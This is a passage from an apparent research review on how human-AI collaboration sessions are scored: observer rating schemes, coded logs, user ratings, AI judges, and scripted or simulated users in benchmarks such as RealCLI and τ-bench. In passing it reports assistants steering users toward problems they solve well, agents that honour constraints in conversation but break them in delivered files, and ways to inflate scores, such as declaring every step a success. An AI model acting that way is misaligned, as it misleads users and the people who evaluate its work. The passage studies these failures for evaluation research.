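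Steering is harder to detect when an assistant leads a person towards a problem it happens to solve well. Predicting which customers will leave is a familiar task with a clear score, while finding out why they leave may require phone calls that the assistant can't make. If the manager had accepted the prediction model, the session would have looked excellent, with an accepted proposal, a changed goal and an accurate result, but the company still wouldn't know why it was losing customers.

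Researchers can look for steering by comparing the goal changes that the assistant proposed with those that people proposed. For each change, the assistant would attempt both the old and the new problem alone. If the new problem were easier for it in 18 of 20 changes it proposed, but in only 9 of 20 that people proposed, that would be a warning sign. It wouldn't be proof, since the designer who dropped the seat idea also made the problem easier and ended up with the best design. Experts would have to judge whether solving the easier problem gives the person what they need.

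## Scoring recorded sessions: trained observers, users and AI judges

Experts who know what to look for can judge both how a pair worked and which problem it chose. Counting what the partners do isn't enough, because a pair that talks a lot about who does what may be coordinating well or struggling to coordinate. Researchers have scored whole sessions using trained observers, coded logs, users' own ratings and AI judges (language models that score a result or a session).

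### Nine dimensions for trained observers

*A rating scheme for assessing the quality of computer-supported collaboration processes* (Meier, Spada and Rummel, 2007) describes a method for rating video recordings. In the experiments, pairs of one medical student and one psychology student diagnosed a fictional patient over a video link, a task that required knowledge from both fields. The researchers first derived categories from the transcripts of four pairs. Two coders then found it hard to agree when applying these categories to other pairs, because the categories were too specific to the original four conversations. The researchers therefore added ideas from research on conversation, group decisions and coordination, and arrived at nine dimensions.

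| Dimension | What good partners do | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining mutual understanding | Explain technical terms and check that the other has understood | 0.67 |
| Dialogue management | Take turns without confusion | 0.52 |
| Information pooling | Draw out what each of them knows | 0.42 |
| Reaching consensus | Weigh the arguments before deciding | 0.66 |
| Task division | Split the work to suit each partner's expertise | 0.83 |
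| Time management | Keep track of the time left | 0.86 |
| Technical coordination | Use the shared tools well and agree who writes when | 0.82 |
| Reciprocal interaction | Treat each other with respect and contribute equally | 0.48 |
| Individual task orientation | Work actively and avoid distractions | 0.19 and 0.38 |

The last dimension has two figures because raters scored the psychology student and the medical student separately.

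A handbook describes the ideal version of each dimension, and raters use a five-point scale from −2 to +2 to judge how well a pair matches it. The raters scored each 55-minute recording in three blocks so that they had less to remember, and the researchers averaged the three scores. Rating an hour of video took about two hours.

To train, the second rater read the handbook and discussed it with the first author, then watched clips illustrating each dimension and a full recording of a pair that worked together especially well. Finally, the rater scored two practice recordings and reviewed how those scores differed from the trainer's.

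Both raters scored eight of the 40 pairs. The agreement figures are intraclass correlations (ICC), which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between pairs:

ICC = variance between pairs / (variance between pairs + variance from disagreement)

Meier and colleagues treated an ICC above 0.7 as high enough for comparing groups, and only the three coordination scales met that standard. Raters can see whether someone keeps track of time, but they have to infer how committed that person is. Each ICC is also imprecise because it is based on only eight pairs.

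An ICC can be low even when raters disagree little, because it also depends on how much the pairs differ from each other. Suppose disagreement adds a variance of 0.2. If the variance between pairs is 0.8, the ICC is 0.8. If nearly everyone works hard and the variance between pairs is only 0.05, the same amount of disagreement gives an ICC of 0.2. This may partly explain the figure of 0.19, since the psychology students' scores for task orientation varied less than the pairs' scores for time management in all five experimental groups.

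The ratings detected the effects of teaching. Pairs that had watched and discussed a model collaboration scored 2.2 points higher on time management than pairs without instruction. However, Meier and colleagues found no substantial correlation between any dimension and an expert's grade for the diagnosis. They suggest that the diagnoses were hard to grade reliably, which is plausible, but these aspects of collaboration may also have mattered little for the diagnosis. Researchers who use the scheme still need a separate outcome measure.

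### From video calls to chat

A session with an AI assistant usually consists of text and shared files, which the scheme's first adaptation matches more closely than the original does. In Voyiatzaki, Meier and colleagues (2008), *Rating the quality of collaboration during networked problem solving activities*, pairs of first-year computer science students used a chat window and a shared whiteboard to turn a written algorithm into a flowchart. Software replayed each session from its log, so raters could watch it like a video.

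The researchers revised the definitions over several rounds, using six pairs from earlier studies, and settled on seven dimensions. They kept mutual understanding and individual task orientation. The other five are the flow of collaboration, exchanging knowledge and explanations, argumentation, structuring the work and its timing, and cooperative orientation. They tested the adapted scheme on 101 sessions and found high agreement on all seven dimensions (Kahrimanis, Meier and colleagues, 2009, *Assessing Collaboration Quality in Synchronous CSCL Problem-Solving Activities*). The low agreement on some of the original dimensions was therefore fixable, at least for student pairs who all did the same kind of task.

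### Which dimensions suit an AI partner?

Mutual understanding, information pooling and task division need the least change. In the coffee company's session, good pooling would mean the assistant asks what the drivers have heard from customers, and the manager asks which comparisons the data can support. Raters should judge by what the assistant does next, as with the uptake of proposals. For task division, they should also drop the handbook's requirement that partners share the work equally, because it exists to keep either person from wasting time waiting, and nobody loses anything when an assistant waits.

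The handbook's description of reciprocal interaction has to change more. It describes partners who contribute equally and make decisions together, but a manager who is accountable for the result shouldn't have to share every decision with software. Raters could instead check whether each partner's objections get a proper answer and whether the assistant leaves the manager's decisions to the manager.

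Individual task orientation is the hardest to apply to an assistant. The handbook counts expressions of interest, enjoyment and pride as signs of motivation, and an assistant can produce these in every message. The original definition still works for the person, but the assistant's score should depend on actions, such as finishing each part of the task and testing the result.

Simplifying the scheme can undo its main advantage. *Multimodal learning analytics of collaborative patterns during pair programming in higher education* turns the dimensions into rules worth one, three or five points. For mutual understanding, students get one point if they never or rarely sought feedback from each other, and five if they frequently did so and reached an understanding. Such rules are easier to apply, but they bring back counting how often a behavior occurs. An assistant that ended every message with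 "Does that make sense?" would meet the frequency part of the five-point rule.

### Coding the log instead

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a web application in which a person and an agent share a workspace as well as a chat. Either can edit the shared document or send a message without waiting for a turn, and the software notifies the agent whenever the person changes something. The log therefore contains the person's direct changes to the workspace as well as their messages. Those changes made up between 21% and 32% of users' actions.

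In the study with real users, 99 people completed 150 sessions, 50 on each of three tasks. Afterwards they compared the result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from their first request alone.

| | Travel planning | Related-work section | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| 95% interval | 76–96% | 53–79% | 62–86% |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
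| Initiative entropy | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

These win rates probably overstate what collaboration adds. The users compared a result they had just worked on with one they had no part in, and people tend to value their own work. The autonomous agent also never received the preferences that users mentioned later in the session. An independent judge with a note of those preferences could have made a fairer comparison.

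The researchers then read all 150 logs, listed 26 kinds of error, and recorded which ones occurred in each session. Communication failures appeared in 65% of sessions, such as when the agent worked without telling the user or summarized its own changes badly. In 40% of sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by asking again about something the user had already settled. The agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these percentages are a poor guide to assistants in late 2026. The list of errors will stay useful longer, although it may miss faults that only newer agents have.

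### Does balanced initiative make a better session?

*Initiative entropy*, the last row of the table, measures how evenly the partners take the lead. A language model marks each message that directs the work or establishes something both partners can take as agreed. The measure applies the entropy formula from the drone experiments to each partner's share of these messages (pᵢ), with the number of partners (N) as the base of the logarithm:

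H = −Σ pᵢ log_N pᵢ

With two partners, the score is 0 if one never takes the initiative, and an even split gives −(0.5 × −1) − (0.5 × −1) = 1. If one partner takes 90% of the initiative, the score is (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322) = 0.47. A 60/40 split still gives 0.97, so the score hardly changes until one partner clearly dominates. The score is also 0.47 whether the person or the agent takes 90% of the initiative, although an employee would experience those two sessions very differently.

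Balanced initiative doesn't guarantee a good session. Users were most satisfied with data analysis, but initiative was most balanced in travel planning. Shao and colleagues tested agents with a simulated user, with and without an extra step for deciding whether to act, write or wait. For Llama 3.1 on data analysis, this step raised initiative entropy from 0.23 to 0.62, while the quality of completed work fell from 0.43 to 0.40. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.74 and quality barely changed.

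The best split between user and agent depends on what each knows. In data analysis, users mostly asked new questions while the agent wrote and ran the code. In the related-work task, users often had to give step-by-step instructions because they had firm views on how to organize the papers. If the agent had made more proposals there, the entropy would have been higher, but the user might have been even more annoyed.

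### What users' ratings measure

Only the user knows how tiring a session was or whether the result is what they had in mind. But users can't report errors they missed, and they can misjudge even their own speed, as the developers in METR's study did.

Imai and colleagues tested whether users give lower ratings when the same quality costs them more interaction. They ranked sessions by cost (C), by the user's rating (S) and by quality as graded by an AI judge (Q), then calculated the partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that quality can account for:

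r(C,S | Q) = [r(C,S) − r(C,Q) × r(S,Q)] / √[(1 − r(C,Q)²) × (1 − r(S,Q)²)]

If users objected to extra work, the result would be negative. The first three ratings in the table come from sessions in Collaborative Gym and the other three from the visualization task.

| User's rating of | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
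| Communication | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction | 184 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Speed | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | 42 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Confidence in the result | 42 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Satisfaction fell and confidence rose as users put in more effort, while the other four ratings didn't change reliably. Imai and colleagues suggest that people may become more confident because they treat their effort as an investment. A simpler explanation is that some users used the extra messages for checking, which is a good reason to be more confident. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, but a researcher could distinguish them by counting the checks.

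The other four ratings may also vary with cost. With 41 sessions, the 95% interval around −0.14 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.2, so users' ratings of communication may well vary with cost as much as satisfaction does.

More surprisingly, none of the six ratings correlated much with the judge's grade, not even the users' own rating of the outcome. The judge's scores correlated at 0.68 and 0.74 with those of human graders who used the same criteria, so it wasn't grading at random. But users may have used other criteria. For example, a traveller who hates early flights will mark down a plan that satisfies every item on a grader's list. User ratings are therefore reasonable evidence about the experience users were asked to rate, but poor evidence about the quality of the work or the productivity of the session.

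### Fifty professionals at work

Researchers chose the tasks in the tests above. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 50 professionals from 40 occupations to bring problems from their own jobs. Each recorded two sessions of about an hour with Claude, and could also use other AI tools. The study collected 115 hours of screen recordings, along with chat logs and ratings of satisfaction and output quality for individual steps of the work.

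The researchers turned each recording into a graph of human and AI actions. Two annotators then labelled 692 responses to AI output. Participants adopted the output unchanged in 66% of cases, modified it in 19% and rejected it in 15%. For example, a music producer imported a generated track straight into a video project. An architect kept the zoning of a floor plan but rebuilt its walls in design software, and a video producer abandoned a clip because the sound was unusable. All three responses took place outside the AI's chat window, so a chat log would not have recorded them.

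Like Lepine and colleagues' usage score, these labels don't show whether people were right to use the output. Claude told one participant that a video-editing feature worked in the browser, but when the participant tried it, it didn't. The annotators labelled this as a modification. Their guidelines also reserve "reject" for output the participant explicitly turned down, so the count may miss output that people silently ignored. Habits also differ by profession. Lawyers modified 41% of the output they got, while no other group modified more than 22%, so a developer can compare two assistants' adoption rates only if the same kinds of people used both.

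The recordings also allow measures of timing. *Burstiness* compares the average gap between interactions with the AI (μ) to the standard deviation of those gaps (σ):

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Burstiness is −1 when interaction is perfectly regular and near 1 when short bursts are separated by long pauses. Gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 30 minutes give about 0.15. In burstier sessions, participants worked alone for longer before first contacting the AI. A participant's burstiness in one session correlated at 0.59 with their burstiness in the other, so the measure seems to reflect a person's working style at least as much as the assistant's behaviour.

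### When both partners work at once

Satisfaction ratings were lower in sessions where the person and the AI worked in parallel more often (a correlation of −0.24). Hayati and colleagues suggest that working in parallel makes coordination harder. This result seems to conflict with an experiment by Shao and colleagues, in which 20 professionals used the same agent with and without enforced turns. Satisfaction was higher without enforced turns (3.95 against 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis), and 70% preferred that version.

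The two findings are compatible if people like being able to step in but dislike having to work around a slow assistant. In one KOLAB session, a sound designer asked Claude to analyze a promotional video. After almost 20 minutes the designer had finished most of the other work, and the analysis eventually timed out. The designer gave that step the lowest possible rating. A graph of such a session would show parallel work, but the delay caused the dissatisfaction. The experiment changed only whether users had to wait their turn, so it is better evidence than the correlation of how parallel work affects satisfaction.

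### Can an AI judge replace the observer?

KOLAB tests whether models can infer people's reactions from a recording. In the first test, the recording includes the person's response to an AI's output, and the model has to classify it as adoption, modification or rejection. In the second, the recording stops before the response, and the model has to predict it. In the third, the model has to estimate the person's satisfaction with a whole step on a scale from 1 to 5.

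The score for the first two is an average of three F1 scores, one per label. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's "reject" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual rejections it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging F1 equally across the three labels prevents a model from scoring well by always predicting the most common one. A model that always predicted adoption would be right 66% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.79 for adoption and zero for the other two labels, an average of 0.26.

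The table gives results from video alone. The first two columns cover only the items that every model attempted.

| Model | Recognizing the response | Forecasting the response | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
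| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Rejections were the hardest to forecast. GPT-6 had an F1 of only 0.24 on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71% of the outputs that people went on to reject. Showing the models more of the earlier session didn't reliably help. It isn't clear how much better anyone could do, because KOLAB has no human forecasters for comparison and a person's response may depend on something they haven't yet said or done.

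Recognition is a fairer test of an AI judge because the answer is in the recording. GPT-6's F1 for recognizing rejections was 0.73 from video but 0.55 from the chat log, a gap consistent with people often discarding things without telling the assistant. That is accurate enough to help a researcher search a large collection, but not to replace the annotators.

The models' satisfaction scores are worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings averaged 4.83 for steps that users had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5. GPT-6 ranked steps better, but its ratings were off by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 0.68 for predicting 5 every time. Running GPT-6 on every video cost too much, so the models did not all rate the same steps, and small differences between their results mean little.

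Adding the hand-corrected graph and the chat log to the video raised Gemini's correlation from 0.08 to 0.26 and Claude's from 0.14 to 0.30, but lowered GPT-6's from 0.38 to 0.26. This approach isn't fully automatic, because researchers had to rebuild the graphs by hand, often almost from scratch.

### Why high ratings make correlation misleading

Participants rated their satisfaction 5 on 55% of steps, 4 on another 30%, and 1 or 2 on only 5%. KOLAB reports rank correlations, which compare how the judge and the users order the steps. Because 85% of the ratings are 4 or 5, these correlations depend mostly on whether the judge can tell a 4 from a 5, and that difference may mainly reflect how generous a participant is.

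Suppose users rate 100 steps as follows: 55 get a 5, 30 get a 4, 10 get a 3 and 5 get a 1 or 2. Three imaginary judges each divide the steps into two groups, without making a mistake:

| The judge separates | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| 5s from everything else | 0.96 |
| 4s and 5s from everything else | 0.69 |
| 1s and 2s from everything else | 0.42 |

The third judge finds every seriously bad step and raises no false alarms, which is what a company monitoring its assistant would want, but its correlation is barely higher than GPT-6's 0.38. The first judge scores 0.96 even though it doesn't distinguish a slightly imperfect step from a seriously bad one.

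So GPT-6's correlation doesn't by itself show that the model is useless for finding bad steps. Its errors on steps the user rated 1 or 2 are more informative. GPT-6 missed those ratings by an average of 1.8 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.2. Neither model would reliably flag bad steps, although these averages are imprecise because there were so few low ratings. A better test would include more failed sessions and report how many the judge found and how many false alarms it raised.

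An AI judge's performance therefore depends on what it has to judge. Imai and colleagues' judge had a finished product and a list of criteria, and agreed fairly well with people. In KOLAB, the models had to infer a person's private opinion from a screen recording. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) gives an example of what a judge might overlook. A student who can't get a sound to play tells the assistant that they don't understand its advice. One model repeats the general principle, while another explains which two names to compare. A judge that checks only whether the statements are correct could pass both replies. Ding and Tan recommend combining AI judges with structured human assessment, but their paper is an argument with examples and doesn't test this combination.

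### Choosing a combination

| Source | Cost | What it covers | An easy way to raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained observers | About two hours per recorded hour, plus training | Whatever the recording shows | Display the signs of teamwork in the handbook |
| Coded logs | Low once a program does the coding | Messages and edits in the workspace | Make proposals nobody needs |
| Users | A few minutes per session | The experience, including work off screen | Sound certain and leave out doubts |
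| AI judges | Low for text, higher for long videos | Whatever the developer gives the judge | Declare each step a success |

An observer who takes two hours to rate each recorded hour would need 230 hours to rate all of KOLAB. Observers therefore suit small studies of why sessions go wrong, especially if the users then watch a replay and explain what they were thinking. Adding an AI judge to such a study would save little time, because people have to view the recordings anyway.

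To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer should randomly assign users to them and ask users a specific question, such as how tiring the session was. Graders who don't know which version produced each result should score it against the user's own note of what they wanted. An AI judge can do most of the grading if people check a sample from both versions, but a ranking based on the AI judge alone could reflect its bias towards one version's writing. Observers are worth adding when the versions differ in how they divide the work or explain themselves, and the developer can use coded logs to see whether the user or the assistant led.

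An assistant in daily use has too many sessions for observers to review, and users who give up may never fill in a form. An AI judge can flag suspicious sessions for people to review, but reviewers also need to check some of the sessions it didn't flag. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 sessions, and reviewers find 30 bad sessions in a sample of 50 flagged ones and 2 in a sample of 50 unflagged ones. That suggests about 60 bad sessions among the 100 flagged and 36 among the 900 unflagged, so the judge found roughly 60 of 96. The estimate of 36 is very uncertain, because finding 2 in 50 is compatible with anything from about 4 to 120 bad sessions among the 900. Most extra reviewing time should therefore go to unflagged sessions.

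## Scripted and simulated users as test partners

Even an accurate score for a session doesn't show how much of it is due to the person and how much to the assistant. Suppose one employee of the housing association writes a report with assistant X and gets an 8, while a colleague writes one with assistant Y and gets a 7. X may be the better assistant, or the first employee may be better at explaining what the board wants. If the first employee would score two points higher than the colleague whenever they used the same assistant, Y is the better assistant by one point.

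Randomly assigning many users to the assistants evens out such differences. When that costs too much, testers can give every assistant the same partner, either a script or a language model playing the user. The test then measures how well an assistant works with that partner, which may not resemble the people who will use the assistant.

### Scripted classmates in PISA 2015

The largest test with standardized partners scored people instead of AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. In 2015, about 125,000 students in 52 education systems took PISA's first test of collaborative problem solving. Each student worked only with computer programs as teammates and received an individual score.

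Graesser, Kuo and Liao (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving*, describe the framework. It crosses three parts of collaboration with four steps of problem solving, which gives 12 skills:

| | Shared understanding | Taking action | Team organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Find out what teammates think and can do | Find out what kind of teamwork the problem needs | Understand the roles |
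| Representing | Agree on what the problem means | Identify the tasks | Describe the roles and rules |
| Planning and executing | Tell teammates about planned actions | Carry out the plan | Follow the rules and prompt others to do their part |
| Monitoring | Notice and repair misunderstandings | Check the results | Give feedback and adapt the roles |

In a sample task, a student and three computer teammates choose an outing for a group of foreign visitors. A teammate called Brad complains that all the suggested places are boring and wants to go somewhere else. The student picks one of four replies, and earns credit only for agreeing that the visitors should enjoy themselves but saying the team should discuss the suggested places first. This choice counts towards noticing and repairing misunderstandings.

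PISA's designers used computer teammates partly because they had an hour per student and dozens of languages to cover, and because experts would have needed years to analyze free conversations. But they cared more about controlling the test conditions. A student with uncooperative classmates might get an unfairly low score, and a free conversation might never give the student a chance to show some of the 12 skills. With computer teammates, every student could work with several teams, including some with negligent or mistaken members. According to the OECD's *How does PISA measure students' ability to collaborate?* (2017), the teammates bring the problem back to the same state whatever the student answers, so everyone faces the same decisions.

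This control means that the test leaves out much of what makes collaboration hard. Recognizing the best of four replies is easier than thinking of a good one. Students also never face the consequences of a bad choice, whereas in the second housing session a wrong guess about "last year" led to an extra draft for the employee. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objected more fundamentally that collaboration is based on relationships between humans.

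*The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015* (Herborn, Stadler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the substitution matters by replacing the computer teammates with real students. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. Among 386 students, performance didn't differ significantly between human and computer partners, although students took more actions when working with a person. But the human partners also had to choose from preset answers, so they couldn't ramble, change the subject or explain something badly.

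In a stricter comparison, part of a study for the OECD, some students did several tasks with computer partners and then two tasks face to face with another person, where they could say anything. Their performance with the computer predicted their performance with the person moderately well. That is probably good enough for comparing countries, but not for judging how well a particular student works with classmates.

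The test also had to measure something beyond general school ability. In the OECD's *PISA 2015 Results (Volume V)* (2017), students' science, reading and mathematics scores accounted for 62% of the differences in their collaboration scores. Girls scored 29 points higher than boys on the collaboration test, whereas boys had scored 7 points higher in PISA's 2012 test of individual problem solving. This reversal suggests that the collaborative part measures something distinct, though it may partly be skill at spotting the tactful reply. A language model would probably spot that reply too, so a high score on this kind of test would be weak evidence that an assistant collaborates well in a long session.

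### A scripted user for command-line agents

RealCLI, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, tests AI agents by pairing them with a user who follows a script. The agents type commands at a command line to run programs and change files. The 101 tasks include cleaning data, fixing software and preparing slides.

Each task has two versions with the same starting files and the same automatic test of the result. In one version, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the other, a scripted user opens with an incomplete request and holds back about 16 pieces of information. The user shares each piece when the agent asks for it or plainly needs it, and must share them all before the session ends. The user also revises requirements and decides whether to authorize risky steps.

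Every script contains six *probes*, which are situations that show how the agent responds to a particular difficulty. They test five dimensions of collaboration:

| Dimension | Example of a situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The plan fails partway through | Update the plan and tell the user |
| Steerability | The user set a constraint many messages ago | Keep to it |
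| Observation and recovery | A command wrongly reports that it saved a file | Read the file back |
| Trust calibration | A test failed, and the user asks if everything passed | Admit the failure |
| Safety and risk awareness | The user approved a dangerous operation once | Not treat this as approval for the next one |

A language model, GLM-5.3, plays the user. It chooses when to say things and may paraphrase the information, but it must quote the probes word for word and may not hint at the right response. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judges each session against a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items. If the agent's account conflicts with the state of the files, the judge relies on the files.

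The collaboration score combines these answers in four steps:

1. An agent passes a scenario in one task only if it passes every check that applies.
2. Across all tasks, each scenario counts as 1 if the agent passed it at least 75% of the time, and as 0 otherwise.
3. The scenario results are averaged within 22 subdimensions, and those averages within the five dimensions.
4. The collaboration score is the plain average of the five dimensions.

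The *joint score* is task success with the scripted user multiplied by the collaboration score. Claude Opus 5, running in an agent program called Terminus-2, scored 85, 40, 89, 43 and 43 on the five dimensions, in the order of the table. Its collaboration score was 60.2%. It completed 62.4% of the tasks with the scripted user, so its joint score was 0.624 × 0.602 = 0.376, or 37.6%. This was the highest of all 33 combinations of 11 models and three agent programs. These are some of the others:

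| Model and agent program | Task success, full instructions | Task success, scripted user | Collaboration score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminus-2 | 65.4% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Codex | 45.5% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 56.4% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Terminus-2 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
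| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 58.5% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 8.5% |

In the two DeepSeek rows, the same model completed nearly the same number of tasks in both programs, but its collaboration score was almost four times as high in Claude Code. Task success alone is therefore not enough to measure collaboration, and a model's result applies only to the program it ran in. RealCLI's best overall average, 49.2% for Claude Opus 5, is harder to interpret because it combines both task success rates and the joint score across all three programs.

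### What RealCLI's scores hide

The joint score multiplies task success by a collaboration score, so it is lower than task success whenever the collaboration score is below 100%. Liu and colleagues treat this drop as evidence of poor collaboration, but an agent that completed 60% of tasks in both versions and had an excellent collaboration score of 80% would still drop to 48%.

The joint score multiplies two averages, so it also can't show how often an agent succeeds and collaborates well in the same session. Suppose an agent completes its task in half of its sessions and collaborates well in half. It might do both in 50% of its sessions or in none, but the joint score would be 25% either way. Counting the sessions that meet both standards would be simpler and more informative.

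The 75% threshold can turn a small difference in pass rates into a large difference in scores. If an agent's pass rate on every scenario rose from 74% to 75%, its collaboration score would rise from 0 to 100%. Chance also affects the score, because each scenario comes up in only about a dozen tasks. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% has roughly an even chance of passing at least 9 tasks out of 12 and getting full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol's safety score of 0 in Terminus-2 therefore means only that its pass rate was below 75% on every safety scenario. It may still have behaved safely in some tasks.

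The finding that 91.0% of successful interactive runs failed at least one check may be less bad than it sounds. An agent with an 86% chance of passing each of 16 independent checks will fail at least one in 91% of its runs. With a 95% chance per check, it would still fail at least one in 56% of runs. This calculation is rough, because failures on related checks tend to occur together and some checks don't apply. Some failures also matter much more than others, but leaving a stray file behind and exposing a password both count as a failed check.

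The pass rates for individual scenarios are more useful, since they don't depend on the threshold. Across the 11 models in Claude Code, agents followed successive changes to the requirements 98.8% of the time, kept to earlier constraints 54.4% of the time, and handled conflicting instructions properly 29.3% of the time. If an employee says at the start that a letter mustn't name any tenants and then asks for three revisions, the agent will probably make all three, but a name may appear in the final letter.

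When agents broke an earlier constraint, the violation was in the finished files 91.3% of the time. In over half of the cases that also had communication checks, the agent passed all of them. It had responded properly to the constraint in conversation but delivered work that violated it, so a judge who read only the messages would have missed the failure.

Overall task success was similar with the scripted user (46.8%) and without (47.4%). But when the user was added, 17.9% of matched runs went from failure to success and 18.5% went from success to failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction changes which tasks succeed. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because an agent given the same task and instructions twice may also pass once and fail once. Comparing repeated runs of the full-instruction version would show how much of the change comes from the user.

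An audit found that the simulated user kept to its script without doing any harm in 98.0% of the sessions checked. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but it doesn't show that real users would behave the same way. For example, a real user may forget to mention half of the requirements that the simulated user has to state. The requirements also exist before the session starts, so the test covers clarification but not problem framing.

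### Simulated customers in τ-bench

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gives its simulated user more freedom. A task sheet describes what the customer wants, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and a language model writes the customer's messages. The agent can look up and change records in a database, but it has to follow the company's policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. There are 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

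Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%, which overstated its success with people by about 14 percentage points.

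The simulators were easier to deal with. They tended to give all their details at once, for example, while people might open with little more than a name and a request for help. People also complained more directly. In 29.0% of their messages, people wrote something short, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Polite wording appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. To score the similarity on each such feature, Zhou and colleagues used this formula, where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one:

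Similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. For short messages it gives about 7. The overall index averages four groups of such features with two scores for how closely the simulator's task outcomes and ratings match people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Four models trained specifically for simulation or humanlike behaviour did no better. The agent also succeeded less often with them than with people, probably because they couldn't follow the task sheets well.

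The index compares averages, so it can miss differences in how much users vary. If one person in seven is always polite and the rest never are, about 14% of messages are polite. A simulator that makes every customer polite in one message out of seven would match this figure, but the agent would never meet a consistently rude customer. A developer could also tune a simulator to the word lists behind the index without making it behave more like a person. Matching one feature can also make others worse. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt based on their findings, some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a test of 50 tasks.

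Simulated customers were also poor judges of the experience. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more humanlike than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, but rated task success slightly lower. τ-bench's automatic check was a very weak predictor of whether customers would be satisfied. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and in about 67% of those that passed.

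Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic check, and they are partly right. The check gives no credit for valid solutions its designers didn't foresee, and in the original version of τ-bench an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing. But customers can't see the database, so someone whose return went to the wrong address may leave satisfied. A result can therefore deserve to fail the check even when the customer calls it a success.

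### Which tasks and which people simulators get wrong

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined whether simulated customers are equally accurate for all tasks and groups of people. The study used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

In the first experiment, only the model that played the customer changed. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise a reported score by nearly 9 points by choosing a different customer model, without changing the agent.

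For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and set its level by the number of runs in which the agent succeeded, from 0 to 5. The average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the US it was 45.2%, a fairly small difference, partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Averaging the size of the gap over all levels gives a *calibration error* of 15.1 points.

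Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so a fresh set of simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. The overestimate at 60% is harder to explain this way, because most shop tasks were easier than that. New runs should on average have come out slightly higher, which would have widened the gap.

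The simulator also represented some people better than others. This table compares participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries in the statistical tests, but they did between the two US dialects with all ages combined. The dialect difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one simulated customer would have hidden this difference, and a developer who trains an agent against that customer might never discover it.

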